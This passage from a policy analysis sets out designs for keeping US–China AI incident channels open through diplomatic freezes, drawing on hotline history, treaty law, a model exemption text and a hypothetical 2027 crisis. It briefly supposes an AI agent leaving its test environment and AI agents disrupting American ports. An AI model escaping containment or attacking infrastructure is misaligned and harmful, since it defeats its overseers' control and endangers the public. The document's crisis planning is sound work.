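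The arrangements on disease also worked, but badly. On 31 December 2019 Taiwanese health officials asked their Chinese counterparts about the pneumonia cases in Wuhan and received little beyond what the city had already published. Two Taiwanese experts visited Wuhan in mid-January. A contact can survive a freeze and still not provide the information it was set up to share.

Arrangements that needed new agreement fared worst. In January 2018, Beijing opened a northbound air route near the middle of the Taiwan Strait without consulting Taipei, despite a 2015 understanding, and Taiwanese officials had no meeting at which to object. Trade preferences lasted longer, but Beijing then used them against Taiwan by withdrawing lower tariffs on 12 Taiwanese products from January 2024 and on 134 more that June, after Lai's inauguration. Taiwan had gained most from those tariffs, so withdrawing them hurt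 China little.

These cases are only a partial guide to US–China relations. Beijing regards Taiwan's people as compatriots, so it has a political reason to keep flights and rescues going even when it will not speak to their government.

### What separates the survivors

The United States and the Soviet Union kept two technical bodies going through much worse relations. Their navies met every year to review the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The 1985 review took place several months late after a Soviet sentry killed an American officer in East Germany. The Standing Consultative Commission, which handled questions about arms treaty compliance, kept meeting after the Soviets walked out of the main nuclear negotiations in late 1983. It became less useful when Reagan's officials lost faith in private complaints and made their accusations publicly.

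Both Soviet bodies dealt with dangers that each side often faced. Each navy shadowed the other, so each wanted the other's captains to behave. The MMCA lacks this balance. Randy Schriver, a former State Department official whom Kan quotes, argued that China was more interested in stopping American surveillance than in the agreement it had signed.

The groups that survived also spent most of their time on specific cases, such as a drowning fisherman, a failing bank or a near-collision. Specialists can usually resolve such cases without agreeing on the larger dispute. Groups that mostly restate positions have less to lose from a cancelled meeting. Godek and Elmgren's three conditions are therefore not equally important. Officials can write regular dates and a narrow scope into a charter, but not the value each side sees in the work, and the first two conditions give little protection without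 it.

AI looks better than surveillance flights by this standard. The best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so Beijing might at first receive more warnings than it sent. That imbalance would annoy some members of Congress, but it would also give Beijing a reason to keep the group open, and that is harder to secure than Congress's patience.

### Choosing an owner

Four sets of institutions could run the AI group.

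| Owner | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team | Frequent contact that Beijing has so far spared | Ties AI to tariffs and chip controls |
| State Department and foreign ministry | Experience with official notices and negotiation | Beijing has suspended their arms-control talks |
| Defence ministries | Can explain military incidents | Most exposed to a freeze over Taiwan |
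| CAISI and Chinese technical bodies | Staff who understand the models | Little authority, and no clear Chinese equivalent |

The trade team has the political access. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) calls the trade channel relatively frequent and stable after many rounds of talks. But the Fudan scholars also expected AI talks on this track to lean towards trade questions, including export controls. American negotiators kept chip controls out of the September talks, although Stanciuc notes that Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that subject. The talks could repeat the MMCA's early years, with one delegation asking at every meeting to discuss what the other has ruled out.

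AI is also a small item on a crowded agenda. The Chinese account of the September talks, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), gave it a single sentence at the end. Stanciuc writes that when the talks took place, the tariff truce and China's suspension of its rare-earth controls were both due to expire on 10 November. The two governments then chose November for the AI Dialogue, so the officials preparing the first AI session had an urgent trade problem at the same time.

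US–China relations have survived chip controls so far. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department tightened the controls again three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the two presidents still met. But a Chinese negotiator who wanted to respond to the new rules without cancelling a summit could easily cancel an AI meeting held alongside it.

Moving the working group back to the foreign ministries would separate AI from tariffs, but it would also place the group beside the arms-control talks that Beijing stopped in 2024. The AI talks began in the foreign ministries, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that as recently as May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced the agreement to hold an AI dialogue. By October, the ministry's spokeswoman was referring questions to another department.

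The defence ministries should not run the group, but they need some role because civilians could not explain an AI incident on a military network. The two militaries already have a working group on crisis communication, which could handle such incidents separately, using the same terms as the technical group.

CAISI has the right specialists. Elmgren and Koh point out that existing channels lack people who can judge how serious an AI incident is, and a well-briefed diplomat is a poor substitute. CAISI also falls outside the Wolf Amendment. However, it belongs to the Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, so moving the group there would not end its connection to those controls. In September 2025, CAISI published an unflattering evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Chinese engineers may see it as a rival's laboratory.

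China has no single equivalent. The Cyberspace Administration has regulatory power, the industry ministry has a research institute that tests AI systems, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has some of the strongest testing staff. The country's AI safety association brings several such institutions together but is not a government department. If each side named its preferred body, American government testers might end up meeting with academics who had no authority to make commitments on China's behalf.

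The best arrangement is probably for Bessent and He to sponsor the group and sign its charter, because Beijing has a strong interest in keeping their channel open, and for CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration to run the group day to day. Each agency would bring engineers from other institutions, and one diplomat from each side would attend. The group should have its own calendar, so that its next meeting goes ahead even if a tariff round fails. The charter should name the sponsoring posts rather than the people who hold them, and each side should add a second senior official, since the groups of 2023 depended too much on Yellen.

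Putting the group under the same vice-premier as the trade talks would not make it safe, because Beijing would still need the trade talks more.

### Subjects that rivals can share

Safety research can help a competitor, because a method for finding dangerous abilities in a model may also be useful for bringing them out. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues asked whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. They concluded that joint work may be suitable in two areas, shared protocols and research on verification (ways of checking that the other side is keeping an agreement).

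Shared protocols, such as common terms for incidents and rules for recording how a test was run, are an easier place to begin than verification research because they reveal little that a rival could not publish itself. Verification research will matter more if the two governments ever negotiate limits, but it soon raises awkward questions about access to data centres, so it suits a second or third year.

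Testing needs more care. Singer would start the government talks with how to test models for extreme risks. He mentions that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own evaluations, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's. This is encouraging because it means the two sides' specialists can already understand each other's work.

The group should compare how each side looks for dangers, but not what either side found in its own unreleased models. Withholding those findings is not always enough for biological and cyber risks, because the test questions themselves can be sensitive. Specialists could describe how they chose and graded such questions without sharing the questions or answers.

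Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That question is important, but it belongs in the AI Dialogue because it concerns obligations on companies. A technical group that negotiated rules would become more political and easier to freeze.

### A programme for the first year

Four meetings a year would be enough, with most of the work done between them. The group would then miss one meeting in a three-month freeze.

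| Months | Task | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Sign a short charter, exchange contact lists, fix all four dates | Each list names two posts that somebody staffs at all hours |
| 2–12 | Exchange weekly test messages | A record of reply times |
| 3–6 | Sort sample incidents and agree on terms | A bilingual list of definitions with examples |
| 6–9 | Compare evaluation methods on a public model | A joint note explaining differences in scores |
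| 10–12 | Hold a short exercise and plan the next year | Corrected procedures and four new dates |

Contact lists should come first because they take little effort to compile and can be useful immediately. They go out of date quickly, so each side should confirm its list every month. The lists should name posts as well as people, so that calls still reach someone after a listed official is promoted.

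The test messages need only a number and a time, since the incident form is designed separately. Most can follow a schedule, but one a month should arrive unannounced, preferably at night or during a holiday. Suppose the office in Beijing answers 50 of 52 tests within an hour. Ordinary failures would then leave about one message in 26 unanswered within that time, which would give American officials some basis for judging an unanswered alert. Tests of the Washington office would do the same for Chinese officials.

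The working group could start with twenty short cases, some of them real, because arguments about definitions tend to drag on when they start from general principles. In one case, an AI agent leaves its test environment but harms nobody. In another, criminals use an open model to attack a hospital. Each delegation would decide separately whether each case calls for an urgent alert, a routine notice or nothing. The cases they disagreed on would show where the definitions need to be clearer.

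To compare methods, both sides should test the same open-weight model, which anyone can download, with the same published questions in English and Chinese. If the American team scored the model at 40% and the Chinese team at 55%, the gap might come from the Chinese team allowing more attempts, giving the model extra tools or grading more generously. Until the specialists know the cause, neither government can say what the other means when it calls a model dangerous. The work reveals nothing secret, and a team can finish its half at home if a meeting is cancelled.

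When formal meetings between Taipei and Beijing stopped, the contacts that survived were mostly messages between working-level officials. The charter should therefore require each side to send its written work on the date of each scheduled meeting, even if the meeting does not take place. A government could refuse to do that too, but withholding routine documents would draw much less attention than cancelling a visit.

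### Signs that a group is failing

A group can keep meeting long after it has stopped being useful, and official statements are a poor guide, since nearly every session is "candid" and "constructive". Its sponsors should watch for a few plainer signs:

- one side postpones a meeting and does not offer another date within a month
- diplomats replace the engineers in a delegation
- a delegation raises chip controls or Taiwan at two meetings in a row
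- replies to test messages become slower, or stop arriving at weekends
- the group ends its first year without an agreed list of terms
- neither side has brought a real case for six months

One of these signs alone may mean little. An engineer may be absent because of illness, and six quiet months may mean only that there was nothing to report. If several signs appear together, the sponsors should limit the group's work to maintaining contact lists and sending test messages, and spend a few weeks finding out what each side still wants from the group. Adding subjects to revive interest would be a mistake, because every new subject gives someone another reason to call off the next meeting.

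## Agreeing in advance that crisis messages are exempt

Contact lists and test messages can outlast a failing working group, but they are little use if a duty officer has orders not to reply. An exemption, agreed in a calm period, is meant to prevent such orders by committing both governments to continue a named form of communication whatever else they suspend. Washington and Beijing already have several hotlines, but neither has publicly promised to answer them in a crisis.

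### What happened when Washington called

Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on a hotline between their offices in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it the following April. The defence ministries added the Defense Telephone Link in 2008. RSIS lists a 2015 hotline for problems in orbit, and Freeman and McFarland mention a 2016 hotline for cybercrime.

In 1998, Clinton used the presidential line to ask Jiang to help talk Pakistan out of testing nuclear weapons, which was not a dispute between the United States and China. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a year later, Jiang refused to take Clinton's call for several days.

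Nobody used the line in April 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided. According to Freeman and McFarland, China's foreign ministry waited 12 hours to answer the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher. Morris and Marcrum (2022), in *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer*, put the silence at 24 hours and quote an embassy official who called it "the day of phone calls not returned". The two accounts may refer to different calls, but either delay would be far too long for an AI alert.

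The Defense Telephone Link took years to negotiate. Patterson reports in *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries* that President George W. Bush had to raise it directly with Hu Jintao in September 2007, five months before officials signed the agreement in Shanghai. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call in April 2008. He spoke briefly to China's new defence minister, Liang Guanglie, and congratulated him on his promotion, according to *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (2008), a story from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

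Later calls followed the same pattern. David Sedney, who negotiated the link for the Pentagon, recalled in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked Americans for holiday greetings. When a call was about anything more sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and "nothing would happen".

In 2015 the US and Chinese militaries added an annex on using their defense telephone link in a crisis. The terms, which the University of Southern California has put online, are better than the link's reputation suggests. A caller normally gives 48 hours' notice but can request a crisis call without notice. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and if the right person is unavailable, either side may offer someone more junior. However, the arrangement is "on voluntary basis", and the written reply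 may be a refusal.

Beijing could therefore refuse Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon in February 2023 without breaking the annex, provided it replied to the request in time. The annex also left the yearly review of calls to the two ministries' policy talks, which Beijing had cancelled in August 2022. That month Austin and General Mark Milley could not reach their Chinese counterparts about Pelosi's visit, and the cancellation removed the meeting at which American officials should have asked why.

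Milley had done better in autumn 2020, when he reassured Beijing that Trump was not planning an attack. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial dialogues, through which the Pentagon had learned what Chinese officials feared. Milley called again in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, and General Li Zuocheng talked with him for over an hour. RSIS attributes Li's willingness to talk largely to Beijing's uncertainty about American politics.

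### Three reasons for silence

Calls fail for different reasons, and an exemption helps with some more than others. Sometimes nobody on duty has the authority to answer. Sedney describes staff who could accept greetings but nothing else, and the telephone that rang unanswered in March 2009 may be another example. The remedy is the bare confirmation of receipt already suggested for AI alerts. Ruhl's proposal for a text-based hotline also includes one, and Freeman and McFarland think it would suit China's hierarchy, because a junior officer could reassure the sender without committing anyone. The first US–Soviet hotline also carried text, partly to give each side time to read before responding.

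In other cases an officer receives the message but can't answer until political leaders decide what to say, as probably happened in 2001. Morris and Marcrum write that Communist Party leaders must first approve what senior officers will say. An agreement can't make leaders decide faster, but a notice that requires no opinion from them leaves them less to decide. Morris and Marcrum also found that U.S. agencies were poorly equipped to coordinate during a crisis with China. Freeman and McFarland suggest attaching a non-partisan coordinator to the National Security Council who would stay on when the presidency changed hands.

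A leader may also refuse a call to send a signal, as Jiang did in 1999 and the Chinese defence minister did in 2023. Better equipment cannot prevent this, and neither can a promise made beforehand, though a promise can make refusal more awkward. A 2020 PLA textbook on strategy, which Morris and Marcrum quote, advises commanders "to carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". Officers who follow that advice will want to remain free to stay silent, as will anyone in Beijing who believes that hotlines encourage American risk-taking.

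Any of these explanations could account for the unanswered calls of August 2022. Regular receipts would have helped the Americans judge which was right, since a receipt with no further answer would have suggested that the leaders were still deciding.

Morris and Marcrum oppose another hotline because it would raise false hopes. This is a good argument against a new telephone line between ministers, but a weaker one against a text line on which a junior officer only has to confirm receipt. Kevin Chen of RSIS argues that Washington should keep hotlines for true emergencies so that Beijing stops seeing them as a way for Americans to escape blame. His advice suits calls between senior commanders, but a line for written notices needs regular use in calm periods.

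### Notices that outlasted hostility

Other rivals have kept exchanging written notices through much worse relations than those between Washington and Beijing.

| Arrangement | What each side sends | What it outlasted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian launch notices, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of a strategic missile, at least 24 hours ahead | The suspension of New START and the war in Ukraine | Covers planned launches only |
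| India–Pakistan nuclear lists, 1988 | Coordinates of nuclear sites, every 1 January | The Kargil war of 1999 and the conflict of May 2025 | Neither side can check the other's list |
| India–Pakistan prisoner lists, 2008 | Names of the other country's citizens in custody, every January and July | The conflict of May 2025 | Does not oblige either side to release anyone |
| Indus Waters Treaty, 1960 | River data and plans for dams | Wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999 | India suspended it in April 2025 |

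New START limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. By the time Vladimir Putin suspended it on 21 February 2023, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notices under the treaty, many about the location and movement of missiles and bombers. Russia stopped sending them, and the United States stopped in June.

The launch notices continued under a separate 1988 agreement. On 29 March 2023 a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, appeared to announce an end to all notices, including those about missile tests, but the next day he made clear that Russia would still send the ones the 1988 agreement required. If that duty had existed only in New START, Russia would probably have dropped it with the rest. An AI exemption should therefore have its own short agreement, outside the AI Dialogue and any wider deal.

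Russia even warned the United States of a launch that the agreement did not cover, while the two governments were on opposite sides of a war. On 21 November 2024, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said that its nuclear risk reduction centre had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, and the Pentagon confirmed that it had received brief notice.

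Diplomats in the Indian and Pakistani capitals have exchanged lists of their countries' nuclear sites every New Year's Day since 1992, so that neither country attacks the other's reactors by mistake. In May 2025 the two countries struck each other with missiles and drones for four days. They still exchanged prisoner lists on schedule less than two months later, and exchanged nuclear lists on 1 January 2026 for the 35th year running.

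These exchanges are routine, so sending a notice is not a concession, and failing to send one would attract attention. Because they are in writing, a government can approve the contents before a crisis or reduce them to a form. Both sides give and receive the same thing, and no minister has to hold a conversation and risk appearing to plead or give way. The notices also protect the sender by reducing the risk that Washington mistakes a Russian test for an attack, or that Pakistani bombs hit an Indian reactor.

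A record of regular exchanges is encouraging, but it does not guarantee honesty or a timely warning when something goes wrong. India and Pakistan each reportedly left an enrichment plant off the first list. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan, and it publicly admitted the accident only two days later. The two countries had agreed to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles. Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline between their military operations chiefs. An AI incident would be more like this accident than like a scheduled test, because the sender would have to admit an embarrassing failure before it had all the facts.

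Even an agreement with a long record of surviving crises may not hold in the next one. The Indus Waters Treaty, which divides the use of six rivers between India and Pakistan, survived three wars. But on 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it would hold the treaty "in abeyance". The treaty has no clause that allows this and remains in force until the two governments replace it with another treaty.

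India lies upstream, so it could hurt Pakistan by withholding cooperation and lose little itself. The nuclear lists gave neither side such leverage. But India still warned Pakistan of floods on the Tawi river in August 2025, while the treaty was suspended. It described the warning as humanitarian and sent it through its diplomats in Islamabad instead of the treaty's commission, which had carried such warnings before.

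Chinese scholars can reasonably object that these precedents come from other relationships. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were military equals, while China is the weaker side and cannot safely be as open. They also cite Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassuring others.

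But Beijing does accept launch notices when they suit it. It signed an agreement on them with Russia in 2009 and later extended it. On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific and told Washington beforehand, two months after it had halted the arms-control consultations because of Taiwan. The Pentagon welcomed the notice, but it was voluntary, and Beijing has been much more willing to give occasional warnings than to commit to future ones.

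### What treaty law adds

International law can make an exemption harder to drop if both governments intend the text to bind them. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for making and ending treaties, then applies whatever the document is called. It does not apply to memoranda intended only as political understandings, such as the two that the American and Chinese militaries concluded in 2014. The 2008 agreement on the Defense Telephone Link has a stronger form, since the United States published it in its official treaty series (U.S. Department of State, *Telecommunication*, 2012), but its annex on answering calls is voluntary.

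Under Article 63 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, breaking off diplomatic relations does not affect the duties in a treaty unless those relations are indispensable for carrying it out. China joined the convention in 1997. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law. Suspending talks over Taiwan stops well short of closing embassies, so a Chinese official could hardly argue that cancelling some meetings had suspended a binding duty to confirm receipt of crisis messages. The exception matters for drafting because, if notices could travel only through embassies, closing the embassies would give either side a reason to stop.

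When two countries break relations or recall their missions, Article 45 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations lets each ask a third country to look after its interests, if the other accepts that country. Switzerland has done this for the United States in Iran since 1980. The article would give the United States and China a familiar way to appoint a third country to carry notices, but it does not oblige anyone to answer them.

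War is harder to provide for. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed non-binding articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Under Article 3, a war does not automatically end or suspend a treaty between the countries fighting it. Under Article 4, any provisions a treaty has about armed conflict apply. An annex lists kinds of treaty that are likely to continue because of their subject, such as those on humanitarian law and diplomatic relations. AI warnings are not on the list, so the exemption should mention armed conflict explicitly.

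The list includes treaties about shared rivers, but India still put its Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan in abeyance in April 2025. An arbitration court ruled that June that India's decision could not remove the court's authority over a dispute about dams, and India rejected the ruling.

A government that wanted to close an AI line lawfully might call the closure a countermeasure. Under the law of state responsibility, a country may sometimes withhold what it owes another in response to that country's unlawful act. Washington used this argument in June 2023 when it stopped sending its New START notices. Beijing already says that arms sales to Taiwan break American commitments, so its lawyers could easily make the same argument for not answering the AI line.

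The American president could probably make a binding exemption through an executive agreement, which doesn't need the Senate vote that a formal treaty does. The agreement would be hard to keep secret, because American law requires the State Department to publish most such agreements. Publication is acceptable if the text is dull and the governments hold no signing ceremony.

### A model exemption

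The following text leaves the contents of the notice to the incident form and covers only the promise to keep receiving it.

1. Either government may send the other a written notice of an AI incident at any hour. The sender decides what is an incident.
2. A duty officer will confirm receipt within one hour, without asking anyone's permission. The confirmation expresses no opinion about the notice.
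3. Both governments will do this whatever the state of their relations, including when they have suspended other contacts, broken off diplomatic relations or entered an armed conflict.
4. If the direct line fails, the sender may use an embassy or an agreed third country. The hour begins when the notice arrives.
5. Neither government may suspend this arrangement, even as a countermeasure. Either may end it with six months' written notice.

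A government that wanted to escape these duties without openly renouncing them could attack almost every phrase.

| Phrase | Possible evasion | How well the text copes |
|---|---|---|
| "at any hour" | Declare "maintenance" whenever tension rises | Fairly well, because clause 4 provides other routes |
| "The sender decides" | Complain that the sender is flooding the line with trivia | Well: the complaint can wait for a meeting, and the receipt is still due |
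| "A duty officer" | Let a computer confirm notices that nobody reads | Poorly, unless the officer must copy back a code from inside the notice |
| "without asking anyone's permission" | Secretly order the officer to wait | Poorly, though unannounced tests may reveal the delay |
| "expresses no opinion" | Claim that a receipt would endorse the sender's story | Well |
| "whatever the state of their relations" | Argue that sovereignty over Taiwan overrides any agreement | Fairly well: the argument is available, but the breach would be plain |
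| "armed conflict" | Cut the line as a military necessity | Poorly |
| "Neither government may suspend" | "Postpone" the service, or just stop answering | Fairly well, because a missed hour is a breach under any name |
| "six months' written notice" | Give notice in a quiet month, before a planned crisis | Partly: the notice would itself be a warning |

The text leaves out Taiwan because Beijing would not sign a document that treated the island as one of several possible disputes with a foreign government. The words "whatever the state of their relations" already cover a Taiwan crisis.

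Washington should watch for additions to the draft even more carefully than for deletions. A Chinese negotiator might propose a harmless-looking preamble that bases the arrangement on "mutual respect" or on each side's "core interests". Lawyers use a treaty's preamble to interpret its duties, so Beijing could later say that an arms sale had removed the basis for the promise. American lawyers might add "consistent with national security", which would do as much damage. Phrases such as "where possible" and "on a voluntary basis" would make the promise as weak as the 2015 annex.

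Under the MMCA, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS 1998), either side may end the agreement with three months' written notice, and the two sides settle disagreements by consultation. In 2022, Beijing cancelled a meeting but left the agreement in force. A consultation clause is little help in a freeze, because consultations are the kind of contact that Beijing cancels, so the model omits one. The model's longer notice period gives more protection, but no exit clause can stop a government from staying in the agreement and ignoring it.

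The draft can remove the excuses that let a government stay silent while denying that it has broken any commitment, though no wording can make a government answer if it is determined not to. The draft also gives a cautious duty officer a document to cite. In a crisis, the officer may be afraid to act without orders, and a standing order from the top of the government would address that fear directly. Each side should therefore issue this order internally before signing and show the other a copy.

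The promise could also backfire. An angry leadership might be more tempted to break an explicit commitment to answer than to ignore an ordinary call, because breaking the commitment would send a stronger signal. This risk is tolerable if the line is useful to both sides and attracts little attention. If Beijing would not agree to all five clauses, the second is the one to keep, because an hourly receipt is useful even without a promise about war or broken relations.

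### The military memorandum of 2026

The US and Chinese militaries are negotiating a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that could exempt crisis messages. In early November 2025, after meeting China's defence minister, Pete Hegseth announced that the two countries would set up military channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. Freeman and McFarland called such announcements a ritual with little practical effect. At the September 2026 summit, the militaries agreed to sign the memorandum as soon as possible. Xinhua's short bulletin *Urgent* (2026) mentions it alongside continued cooperation in searching for the remains of American soldiers in China. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the one-page Chinese statement as "light on details".

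The working group on crisis communication is the obvious place to negotiate this exemption. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia, led the American side at the group's November 2026 meeting, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. The American account, published by Newsroom America, describes the group as annual and reports that it discussed how to communicate "expediently and effectively". China's defence ministry called this the group's fourth meeting. If that count begins with the first session in October 2020, the group has met less than once a year. Neither account mentions a signed memorandum or a promise to keep any line open during a dispute.

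The US may be partly responsible for the delay. On 15 November the Russian magazine Profile (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reported that talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because of disagreements inside the US administration. The two sides were trying to agree before the Shenzhen summit. No report of a signing had appeared by 5 December, and no public description of the draft mentions an exemption.

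If the two militaries sign a memorandum, whether its terms are binding will matter more than how many new channels it creates. Words like "should" and "voluntary" would leave the Defense Telephone Link's main weakness in place, while a duty to confirm written messages when other contacts are suspended would be new. Even a good memorandum would be a risky place for the AI exemption, because it would belong to the defence ministries, whose contacts Beijing usually cuts first. The AI negotiators could still copy its wording, but they should not wait for it, since nothing in the September commitments protects the AI incident channel from a freeze.

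## Combining the designs and testing them against a crisis

An exemption would protect only urgent warnings, so the two governments also need somewhere to agree on terms, compare tests and repair the relationship afterwards. The table compares the four designs with the AI Dialogue the two governments announced in September 2026.

| Channel | Speed | Authority | Technical depth | Chance of surviving a freeze | Cost |
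|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue, for comparison | Months | High | Low to moderate | Low | Little money, much of ministers' time |
| Scientists and Track 1.5 | Months | None | High if engineers attend | Fairly high, lower with a state host | Low |
| Side meetings at multilateral forums | Weeks to months | Moderate | Low unless specialists travel | Moderate, but poor in the first days | Very low |
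| Technical working group | Weeks | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Alert line with an exemption | Hours | Enough to warn, not to negotiate | Moderate | Moderate, and untested | Highest of the four designs |

These ratings are judgements based on past crises, and those in the survival column are the least certain. The alert line costs the most because it must be staffed around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one desk needs at least five people working 40 hours each, and probably six to cover holidays and illness. An existing watch office could share the work. Elmgren and Koh point out that the State Department already hosts the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center and could support an AI equivalent in the same way.

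### Why several channels protect less than they seem to

The September summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Having several groups instead of one adds less protection if the same decision can close them all.

The chances below are pure invention, chosen to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose that in a Taiwan Strait crisis the official dialogue has a 0.2 chance of surviving, the working group 0.4, Track 2 0.8 and the alert line 0.6. If each closes or survives independently of the others, the chance that all four close is

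0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.038

and the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.038, or about 0.96.

Now add a 0.25 chance that leaders in one capital issue a single order that closes everything. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one event defeats several safeguards at once. The four channels can help only in the other 0.75 of cases, so the chance that at least one survives falls to

0.75 × 0.96 = 0.72

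Even this figure is flattering, because the likeliest survivor is Track 2, and scholars can't deliver an urgent warning. Only the alert line works within hours. The chance of getting a message through in that time is therefore

0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45

A second alert route with a 0.7 chance of surviving helps a good deal. Both routes fail together with a chance of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so at least one works with a chance of 0.88, and

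0.75 × 0.88 = 0.66

Adding more routes soon stops being worthwhile. A third route, also at 0.7, would raise the result only to 0.72, and no number of routes could raise it above 0.75. An exemption that halved the chance of the general order covering the alert routes would do more, raising the result to 0.875 × 0.88 = 0.77.

The second route also has to fail for different reasons from the first. If both routes ended at the same desk in Beijing, or ran through the same damaged network, the 0.66 would be too high. The memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries promised in September might provide a second route, but Beijing usually cuts military contacts first, so a neutral country's relay is a better choice.

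The 0.25 figure may be too pessimistic for an arms sale, because Beijing kept some channels open in all seven past episodes. But an order to stop all contact on AI is easier to imagine than an order to stop contact on every subject, and it would have the same effect on the AI channels.

### A crisis in the autumn of 2027

Suppose the two governments have put all four designs in place by the autumn of 2027. The State Department and CAISI staff the American end of the alert line, the Cyberspace Administration of China staffs the Chinese end, and Switzerland relays a copy of each notice. The $14 billion arms package is still on hold. It was already on hold in September 2026, when Taiwan's defence minister said that American arms sales to the island were unchanged (ABC News, *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged*, 2026).

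| Time | Event | Channel that acts | Who decides | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Washington approves the package | Embassies carry the protest; test messages continue | Trump on the sale, Xi on the response | Nothing yet |
| Day 9 | Chinese forces rehearse a blockade | Military lines, if anyone answers | Commanders at sea, then the leaders | A call between defence ministers |
| Day 10 | Beijing suspends the AI Dialogue and postpones the working group | The group's written exchange; the alert line | China's top leaders | Official meetings |
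| Day 12 | AI agents disrupt American ports | The alert line and the Swiss relay | Duty officers on the notice, Trump on retaliation | The one-hour receipt |
| Days 13–20 | Chinese engineers find the same agents | Short technical notices; embassies for accusations | Leaders on both sides | Agreement on who was responsible |
| Week 5 | The exercise is over | A small Track 2 group, by video | The Chinese delegates' employers | Several engineers don't get permission |
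| Week 7 | Officials attend an APEC meeting in Vietnam | A side meeting, which both call informal | Heads of delegation | Reopening the dialogue |
| Month 5 | The presidents meet | The resumption procedure | The presidents | Months of testing work are out of date |

In earlier disputes over arms sales, Beijing is known to have stopped only military contacts and arms control talks. In this scenario, it also stops the AI talks that grew out of the trade consultations. It makes sense to plan for a harsher case, and a package that Washington has withheld for so long could provoke a stronger reaction than earlier sales did.

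#### Before the incident

In the first eleven days the duty offices have little to do beyond exchanging their weekly test messages, which they should continue. An official in Washington might want to stop the messages to protest the exercise, but that would save nothing and would make the next silence harder to interpret.

The two governments should discuss the naval confrontation on lines other than the AI line. The Hoover Institution (2023) wrote a simulation of such a crisis, in which Chinese navy, coast guard and militia vessels shadow an American carrier group. In the players' brief, an American spokesperson calls the US activity a "routine exercise", while China's foreign ministry warns that the United States is "playing with fire". If American officials used the AI line to argue about the carrier, the Chinese officer would have good reason to stop reading messages sent on it.

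#### The first twelve hours

On Day 12, at 2 a.m. in Washington and mid-afternoon in Beijing, computers that schedule containers at two West Coast ports start issuing false instructions. A security company traces the instructions to AI agents. The agents use a modified version of a Chinese open model and run on rented machines in a third country, so almost anyone could have deployed them. Suspicion would still fall on Beijing. AsiaOne reported that Bessent was already warning in November 2026 about "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks.

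The ports' operator tells the government at 4 a.m. that the ports have stopped. A duty officer could send Beijing a notice half an hour later, but the Pentagon objects to revealing the stoppage while China's navy is rehearsing a blockade. The objection is reasonable, and the notice can meet it by leaving out the ports and the extent of the damage. It only needs to include the signs that let engineers recognise the agents and a statement that Washington doesn't yet know who sent them.

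The officer must be able to send this without a White House meeting, which could easily delay it until noon. The rules should not require proof first either. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* argues that rules requiring confirmed harm may trigger a response only after the harm is irreversible, and that legal tests may be impractical under time pressure. Under the exemption, the sender decides what counts, so the officer does not have to prove anything.

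The notice leaves at 4:30 a.m., and the relay's computer confirms delivery ten minutes later. No officer in Beijing sends a receipt by the 5:30 deadline. One arrives through the relay at 9 a.m., three and a half hours late, which is a breach. The Chinese duty officer had asked a superior for permission, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary. While it waited, Washington at least knew that the message had reached the right computer.

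Those hours are dangerous because officials in Washington will be discussing retaliation. Members of two House committees and their staff practised a similar discussion in July 2026, when they weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure in an exercise run by CSIS, a Washington think tank (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). The ports pose a harder problem because the attacker may be a criminal, or there may be no attacker at all.

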